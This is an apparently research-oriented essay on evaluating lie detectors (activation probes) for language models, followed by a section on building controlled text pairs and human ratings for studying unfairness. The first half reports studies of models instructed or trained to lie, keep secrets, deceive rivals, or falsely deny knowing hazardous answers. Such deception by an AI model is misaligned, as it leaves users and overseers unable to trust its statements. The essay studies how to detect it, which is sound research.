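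Lies can differ measurably from other false statements. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) tested a detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

It is hard to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say the sky is green may believe otherwise, may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said. Role-play raises the same doubt, because the model may adopt the character's beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) conclude in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that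 the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

The table shows which properties differ between the two sides in some common designs.

| Design | Falsehood | Belief that it is false | Intent to mislead | Instruction to lie | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair with an inserted statement | Same | Same, unless the role changes it | Presumably differs | Differs | Wording of the instruction, role |
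| True and false statements | Differs | Differs if the model knows the facts | None | None | How probable the statement is |
| Model's own answers after honest and dishonest instructions | Differs | Differs if the model knows the facts | Presumably differs | Differs | Wording of the instruction, often role |
| Honest and dishonest replies inserted after the same prompt | Usually differs | Usually differs | Unclear | Same | Wording of the reply |
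| Model's own answers when it has a reason to lie | Usually differs | Usually differs | Usually differs | None | Scenario, wording of the reply |
| Answers by an assistant and by a character with false beliefs | Differs | Differs by the assistant's standards | Unclear | None | Description of the character |

In the third design, all four properties may differ at once. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree when each item appears once with each instruction. If $d_h$ is the share of replies that are lies after the honest instruction and $d_d$ the share after the dishonest one, the labels agree on a share

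$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h)+d_d\right].$$

In the secret-value game, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8 percent of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8 percent when instructed to be dishonest, so labeling replies by instruction matched labeling them by whether the model lied in 78.5 percent of cases. Gemma 2 9B always obeyed, so the two sets of labels were identical. More data from a model that always obeys can't show whether a probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lie.

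### Characters with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions both as a helpful assistant and in character, giving 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character clearly got wrong. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says.

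In this form, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both the true and the false answer come after the character's prompt. A model told that it is a conspiracy theorist says in one text that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it. The true answer is now out of character and usually less probable.

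Three further tests set truth against one suspected confound at a time:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz rewards wrong answers for many rounds, so a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows either answer.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

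The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, trained classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, main direction of the differences | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
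| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructed answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |

The first probe did well when the prompts differed but slightly worse than chance when they were the same. The probe scored 0.819 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserting an answer the model hadn't written can't explain the drop.

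All six probes in the table tended to rate an obedient falsehood as more truthful than a disobedient truth. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this link between truth and compliance helps explain the failures with shared prompts. It can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table but the highest score with shared prompts. Results also differed widely between the two kinds of instruction-pair probe, which used nearly the same pairs but different methods and layers. On Gemma 3 27B, the order of their scores with shared prompts was reversed, at 0.613 and 0.201.

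The characters' falsehoods also aren't lies on every definition. If a model playing a flat-earther temporarily believes that the Earth is flat, a probe that tracks this belief detects falsehoods poorly but could still detect lies well. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's beliefs as the standard because a user reads the same false claim whether or not the model believes it at the time. This is a good reason to want a detector based on the assistant's beliefs, but it doesn't show what the model believes in character.

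### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe meant to detect truth can also end up detecting the answer a model is about to give. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt might state that a flag is set to 1. The model should tell an ally 1 and a rival 0. If the researcher trains the probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are the same in every example, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe detects.

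With rivals, the two labels are always opposites. The same probe's AUCs for them must therefore add up to 1:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. Probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on average at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 at detecting the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model stopped representing the truth when it lied.

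The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the true value, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading something the model had computed.

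Testing the probe on new examples of the same kind, as is usual, can't detect the problem. In another experiment, two probes classified every new ally conversation correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Training on allies doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that gave every rival the same answer, whatever the truth.

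### Different lies, different probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' performance. The layer explained 2.7 percent, the set of facts 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0 percent.

They conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statement. The result does show that content matters little, but the wording of the instructions would also matter most if the probes mainly recognised kinds of instruction.

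The researchers wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, to see whether different lies need different instructions. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard pair had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain came on a set of questions where prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly. The standard probe scored 0.374 on this set, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

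The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic because the researchers chose each probe on the data they used to score it. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of them, compared with about 3 by chance. But these examples also came from instructions to deceive, with different wording, so this test doesn't show that the probes would detect the same kinds of lie without an instruction to deceive.

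*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told without instruction. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had. Measured over the response, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008.

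Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed examples with a balanced accuracy of 98.0 percent (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies). The best probe trained on instructed examples reached 89.3 percent on spontaneous ones. When the probes also had to name the kind of deception, those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16.4 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3 percent of omissions. An explicit instruction may give a probe an easy signal that spontaneous lies lack. But the labels also came from different sources, the instruction for instructed examples and a judge for spontaneous ones.

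Mixing kinds of lie in the training data isn't a reliable remedy. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and tested them on four datasets at two depths. The best training set varied across these tests, and the full mixture was never best, though they didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. Even so, all the kinds of lie in a mixture can share the same confound.

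### When a narrow probe is enough

A probe that detects one kind of deception can be useful to someone who knows which kind to expect. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind worries them most, write instruction pairs for it and test the probe on matching scenarios. In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classifies it as honest.

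Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will help as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. Their results leave the weak hope plausible but show that current methods cannot fulfil the strong one. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81 to 85 percent on lies that a prompt had asked for, but 50 to 65 percent on models trained to hide a belief that the researchers had verified, where guessing gives 50 percent.

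Claims about a narrow probe should therefore be limited to what it was built to detect. Researchers can use matching examples to test whether a probe detects denials under social pressure in the model they studied. Calling the same probe a lie detector implies that they have separated the properties in the table, which requires different stimuli.

### Adding the cases that come apart

Whenever two properties usually occur together, a researcher can add texts that have one without the other. For example, harsh truths and kind lies separate honesty from pleasantness.

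| Properties to separate | Texts to add |
|---|---|
| Falsehood and the instruction to lie | True and false statements after each instruction |
| Falsehood and belief | Honest mistakes |
| Lying and obedience | True answers that break an instruction, and false ones that follow it |
| Lying and role-play | Honest characters, and lies told without a role |
| Lying and the wording of the reply | The same sentence as a lie and as an honest answer |

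Von Klinski and colleagues used the third kind. They started with true and false statements and added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, one prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the instruction, and "No" counts as dishonest. With the same two topics as before, adding these questions raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.975 on the characters with shared prompts, and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test. The second gain is less surprising, because truth conflicts with obedience in the added examples in the same way as in the test.

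The new questions made up only a third of the training data. In the rest, the model had to state a fact, so the true statement was also the obedient one. The trained classifier evidently learned to ignore obedience anyway. But a steering vector built from these data as a difference in means would still contain a third of the effect of obedience, because two thirds of the true replies obey, compared with one third of the false ones. Removing that effect would require equal numbers of both kinds of example.

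*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used the last kind in the table. It studied models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although they have shown that they know it. Of 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most honest replies weren't, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge distinguished lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.916.

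The researchers kept the wording fixed by putting the same denials, such as "I do not know the answer", after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The difference in means between the two sets gave a "knowledge direction". They used real lies and honest denials with the same wording to compare this direction with others built from honest and deceptive characters.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best of three character directions | Upper limit for random directions |
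|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The last column gives the 97.5th percentile of AUC among random directions. The knowledge direction's AUC exceeded it clearly in two models and narrowly in Qwen. The Gemma test is weak evidence because it included only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence.

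Keeping the reply the same meant that the questions differed instead. A classifier given only the text distinguished the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time in a later set of matched questions. The lies and honest denials used for testing also followed different questions. A stricter design would ask a model the same question before and after it learns the answer, or add the answer to one prompt in each pair and an irrelevant fact of the same length to the other.

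Even a probe that passes every such test may depend on a confound nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but 0.171 on the characters with shared prompts.

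## How would one build pairs for unfairness, step by step?

Adding texts in which two properties come apart also works for unfairness. The following example is an illustration, not part of a published dataset. It starts with a decision that many people would call fair:

"Ana did most of the work and Ben did little. The manager gave Ana the larger share of the bonus."

Changing "Ana" to "Ben" in the second sentence makes the decision unfair, if rewards should go to the person who did the work. The two texts differ by one word, but a model could tell them apart just by who gets the money. The researcher therefore has to include every combination of who did the work and who gets the money.

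### From two texts to eight

Swapping the names in the first sentence changes who did more work but still puts the harder worker first. The sentence becomes "Ben did most of the work and Ana did little," so giving Ben the larger share is now fair and giving it to Ana is unfair. The first person mentioned therefore gets the larger share in both fair texts and in neither unfair one. A model could separate fair from unfair by the order of the names, without using "most" or "little."

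Swapping "most" and "little" instead of the names fixes this. The new first sentence is "Ana did little of the work and Ben did most." Ana now comes first in all four texts, and she gets the larger share in one fair text and one unfair one.

In both fair texts, the person who did "most" gets the "larger" share. Both words refer to a large amount, so a model could still tell fair from unfair texts by checking whether they go with the same person, without representing what people deserve. Adding a version of each text with "chores" in place of "bonus" brings the total to eight and breaks this link, because someone who has done most of the work shouldn't also get most of the chores.

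| | First sentence | Who gets the larger share | Of what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana did most, Ben little | Ana | Bonus | Fair |
| 2 | Ana did most, Ben little | Ben | Bonus | Unfair |
| 3 | Ana did little, Ben most | Ana | Bonus | Unfair |
| 4 | Ana did little, Ben most | Ben | Bonus | Fair |
| 5 | Ana did most, Ben little | Ana | Chores | Unfair |
| 6 | Ana did most, Ben little | Ben | Chores | Fair |
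| 7 | Ana did little, Ben most | Ana | Chores | Fair |
| 8 | Ana did little, Ben most | Ben | Chores | Unfair |

Texts 1 and 3 contain the same words in a different order, yet one is fair and the other unfair. The same is true of texts 2 and 4, 5 and 7, and 6 and 8. An average of static word embeddings ignores order, so it is identical for the two texts in each pair. No classifier that uses only this average can get more than half of the eight texts right. If "most" and "little" are one token each in the model under study, the texts in each pair also line up token by token, so the researcher can use activation patching.

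### The contrast as an interaction

Let $e$ be 1 if Ana did most of the work and −1 if Ben did. Let $s$ be 1 if Ana gets the larger share and −1 if Ben does, and let $g$ be 1 for the bonus and −1 for the chores. A text is fair when the product $e\,s\,g$ is 1 and unfair when it is −1. If $y$ is the model's response to a text, the average for the unfair texts minus the average for the fair ones is

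$$D = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{e,\,s,\,g} e\,s\,g\;y(e,s,g).$$

Statisticians call this a three-way interaction, because the effect of any one of the three properties depends on the other two. No single property or combination of two affects $D$. Suppose a model's response is 1 whenever "most" and "larger" go with the same person, and 0 otherwise. In the four bonus texts, the fair average is 1 and the unfair average is 0, so the model seems to detect fairness perfectly. In the four chores texts, the averages are reversed. Over all eight texts, both averages are 0.5, so $D$ is zero.

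To build a steering vector, the researcher replaces $y$ with the activation at the last token. Because the last word decides whether a text is fair, the researcher can also run Li and Kim's check, in which a probe applied just before that word should do no better than chance at telling fair texts from unfair ones.

### What still differs

In all eight texts, one person gets a larger share and the other a smaller one, so the losses are well matched. But the unfair texts describe a worse situation, and a more surprising one, because managers don't usually reward the person who did little. $D$ may therefore measure badness or surprise.

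One control keeps the outcome and removes the decision. Changing "The manager gave" to "The lottery gave" in all eight texts leaves the same mismatch between work and reward, but nobody chose it. Suppose $D$ is 1.0 for the manager and 0.6 for the lottery. Then at most 0.4 is specific to the manager's decision, and the rest is a response to the mismatch. This control is useful because, when the prompt had no cue word, the attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied mattered about as much for bad luck as for bad conduct.

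However, a lottery also makes the outcome less surprising, since either person could have won. A second control keeps the manager and an odd decision, but makes the decision a breach of a different norm:

"Ana knew plenty about wiring and Ben knew little. The manager gave Ben the larger share of the repairs."

This is more imprudent than unfair. The researcher can cross it in the same way, by swapping "plenty" and "little" and replacing "repairs" with "lessons", which makes it sensible to choose Ben. If $D$ is as large for these eight texts as for the original texts, the model may be responding to any poor decision by a manager. If $D$ is large only for the bonus and the chores, unfairness is a much better explanation.

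### What this control costs

Any scenario that has to allow three swaps will probably sound a little unnatural. For example, "Ana did little of the work and Ben did most" is grammatical, but few people would write it. Ivanova and colleagues admit that some of the items they built from templates are "semantically weird". They considered having language models fill in the templates but note that this can introduce confounds that inflate the models' scores.

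The texts also cover only a narrow part of unfairness. In all of them, one person divides something between two others who did different amounts of work. A vector built from them could miss biased rules, broken promises and stolen credit. The eight texts count as one scenario regardless of the names and the job, so the researcher needs dozens more scenarios with different rewards and burdens, such as praise and blame or holidays and night shifts.

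Even then, a result from these texts is only a hypothesis about unfairness in general. To test it, the researcher can collect stories that people wrote for other reasons, such as complaints about employers or landlords, and have readers rate each one for unfairness, badness and surprise. The response found in the controlled texts should predict the unfairness ratings even among stories that are equally bad and surprising. It should also predict them better than static embeddings do, because natural stories are full of words like "deserve" and "favourite", which could predict the ratings on their own.

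Existing steering studies can supply topics for the pairs, but not always the contrast needed. The scenarios in *IDEEA* (2026), a study of steering methods, include sharing a pizza with one bigger slice, parents who give one child a bigger gift, and executives who earn 20 times as much as new staff. The study combines these scenarios with descriptions of a persona, such as a self-interested person who often disregards how others are affected. Contrasting two personas captures an attitude to fairness, while the texts about Ana and Ben vary whether the event itself is fair.

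### Asking people

So far the verdicts in the table are only the researcher's opinion. Readers may think, for example, that a manager gives more chores to the better worker because that worker will get them done. The researcher therefore needs ratings from people who don't know the purpose of the texts, as Liga and colleagues had for their 227 pairs. Each rater should see only one version of a scenario and score it separately for unfairness, badness, surprise and imprudence. The unfair texts, but not the imprudent ones, should score higher on unfairness.

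Separate questions matter because people can agree about one aspect of a text and disagree about another. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits*, the agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.977 for which version was better but 0.738 for which kind of standard was involved. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found a larger gap in 100 everyday dilemmas. Its three annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.92) on whether an action would benefit the person described, but much less (about 0.32 to 0.36) on which action was preferable. Agreement that Ben gains from getting the bonus is therefore no evidence of agreement that it was unfair.

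Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, give practical advice on the number of raters. They suggest starting with 12 and calculating the reliability of the average rating, which should be at least 0.8. If it is lower, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the factor by which the number of raters has to grow. For a reliability of $r$, it is

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-0.8)}.$$

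With 12 raters and a reliability of 0.6, the factor is 0.32/0.12, or about 2.7, so the study needs 32 raters. Conde and colleagues get 19 for the same case, but their formula gives 32. They also warn that online participants may let a chatbot answer for them. One sign is that a participant's ratings match a popular chatbot's more closely than they match other people's.

Raters can disagree even when their average rating is reliable. If 60 percent of people call a decision unfair and 40 percent call it fair, a large enough sample will give a precise average, but people will disagree about the decision just as much.

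### Asking language models

Language models can rate thousands of texts cheaply, and their ratings of familiar moral scenarios are close to people's. Texts that differ by a word or two are a harder test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 such scenarios and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. Four models and 374 people then rated how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to 4.

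| Scenario and rewording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Over all 30 scenarios, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between the original and reworded ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. A rater this insensitive to wording is useless for texts 1 and 3, which differ only in the order of two words. These models are old, and current ones may well respond to such changes, but a researcher should test whether they do on a sample of the actual pairs before relying on their ratings.

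Another reason for caution is that the verdict on Ana and Ben depends on an interaction. Models that stand in for participants in psychology experiments reproduce interactions less often than main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of published main effects in large replication projects, but only 46 to 63 percent of interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), the figures were 76 percent for main effects and 27 percent for interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so the gap isn't entirely specific to models.

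Newer models don't necessarily agree with people more about fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered. In each question, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the respondent, as one of the pirates, judges their own share. The models agreed with the person they were compared with 55 to 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, agreed 61 percent of the time, less than the much smaller Phi-4. No model could reach 100 percent, because people given the same question often disagreed. But even when compared with the most common human answer to each question, the models agreed only 60 to 82 percent of the time.

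The models were also stricter than people, who accepted about half of the shares that met only a relaxed standard of fairness. Most models accepted far fewer, and the most advanced ones accepted almost none. Models and people agreed most about very large and very small shares, where people also agreed with each other. Models accepted fewer shares when asked whether they were "fair" instead of "acceptable". These results don't settle how well models would rate the texts about Ana and Ben, because Han and colleagues didn't study merit or need, and their respondents judged their own share rather than a manager's decision.

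Models can also reach the same verdict as people while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how people and five models judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept silent. On a six-point scale, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud, and every model's rating rose too. But people's ratings of the doctor's desire to help others barely changed (−0.01), while the models' ratings rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the doctor who reported the fraud as more hostile, while the models' ratings showed no consistent change. If a model rates the manager's decision as bad because it seems unkind, its ratings may match people's for these texts but fail for a kind but unfair decision.

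Conde and colleagues recommend using model ratings only to supplement human ones, and they question whether a language model is the right kind of system to judge moral qualities. One could reasonably use a model other than the one under study to discard obviously faulty drafts, then have people rate every remaining text.

### When people disagree about fairness

The verdicts in the table assume that rewards should follow work, a view that isn't universal. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) tested it with 155 children aged 4 to 11 in a situation much like Ana and Ben's. Pairs of children fished for magnetic cubes and then divided 12 treats between themselves. The researchers had secretly arranged for one child to catch nine cubes and the other three. German children divided the treats in proportion to the catch. Children from the Hai||om, a partly hunter-gatherer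 people in Namibia, divided them more equally and gave merit only a limited role. Samburu children in Kenya, whose herding society gives authority to its elders, took no account of merit. The study shows how children share with each other, and adults might judge a manager differently, but it suggests that the "fair" label on text 1 depends more on culture than it first seemed to.

Adults also disagree about what is fair. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, distinguish three views. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from merit but not from luck, egalitarians reject both, and libertarians accept both. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, but the other two have substantial support in many countries. *Attitudes to inequality*, a 2022 report by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, finds that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic.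 The table shows what each view implies when Ana has done most of the work.

| What happens to the bonus | Meritocratic | Egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager gives Ana the larger share | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| The manager gives them equal shares | Unfair | Fair | Unclear |
| The lottery gives Ben the larger share | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |

The last row is a problem for the lottery control, which assumes that nobody is treated unfairly when luck decides. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that people in both the United States and Norway accept far more inequality when it comes from merit than when it comes from luck. Raters like these may find the lottery texts somewhat unfair, in which case subtracting the texts' effect would remove part of the target concept. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press summary of the sixty-country study, reports that most people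 in China and India opposed redistributing what others had gained by luck, so the control suits their view better. The researcher should therefore have people rate the lottery texts for unfairness as well.

### What to do with contested texts

Researchers usually drop texts that people disagree about. This makes the labels cleaner but narrows the concept under study to the uncontroversial part of unfairness. A model might handle stolen wages as people do but differ from them on inheritance, quotas or executive pay. Dropping these topics would also make models look more human, since Han and colleagues found the closest agreement between models and people where people agreed with each other.

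A small panel doesn't even remove contested texts reliably. Suppose the researcher keeps a text as unfair if at least four of five raters call it unfair. If 60 percent of the population would call it unfair, the chance that it passes is

$$5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.34.$$

So the dataset leaves out two thirds of such texts, and the remaining third look almost as settled as a text on which 95 percent agree.

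The researcher can instead keep every text and record the share of raters who call each one unfair. If 95 percent call one version of a story unfair and 5 percent the other, the gap is 0.90. For a more controversial story, the shares might be 60 and 30 percent, a gap of 0.30. If the model's response is proportional to these shares, the difference between versions should be three times as large for the first story as for the second. This method uses the contested texts as evidence, but it doesn't distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who all find a text mildly unfair.

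Another option is to keep raters' judgments separate. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) trains classifiers on the judgments of individual annotators. It reports that earlier classifiers of this kind often matched, and sometimes beat, those trained on majority votes, while capturing more of the variation between people. A researcher could group raters by whether they call an equal split after unequal work fair, then build a separate vector from each group's labels. If the two vectors differ, adding each one should push the model towards a different verdict on the equal split. This method needs many ratings from each person, and *Learning Moral Diversity* notes that an earlier attempt gave unstable results because it had too few. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) tries to predict which value-laden arguments will divide people, which could help a researcher decide where extra ratings would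 be most useful.

The researcher could also state in the text how the bonuses should be shared, by adding a sentence such as "The team had agreed to share bonuses according to work." Meritocrats and egalitarians should then agree more often about who was wronged. Changing "according to work" to "equally" would make the same decision wrong for a different reason. But with either version the manager also breaks an agreement, so the pairs need another control in which somebody breaks an agreement unrelated to fair shares.

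None of these methods can distinguish a rater with unusual values from one who misread the text, and texts 1 and 3 are easy to confuse. Asking each rater to name the person who did most of the work would catch many misreadings. Having raters judge a few texts again a week later would show whether their unusual answers are stable.
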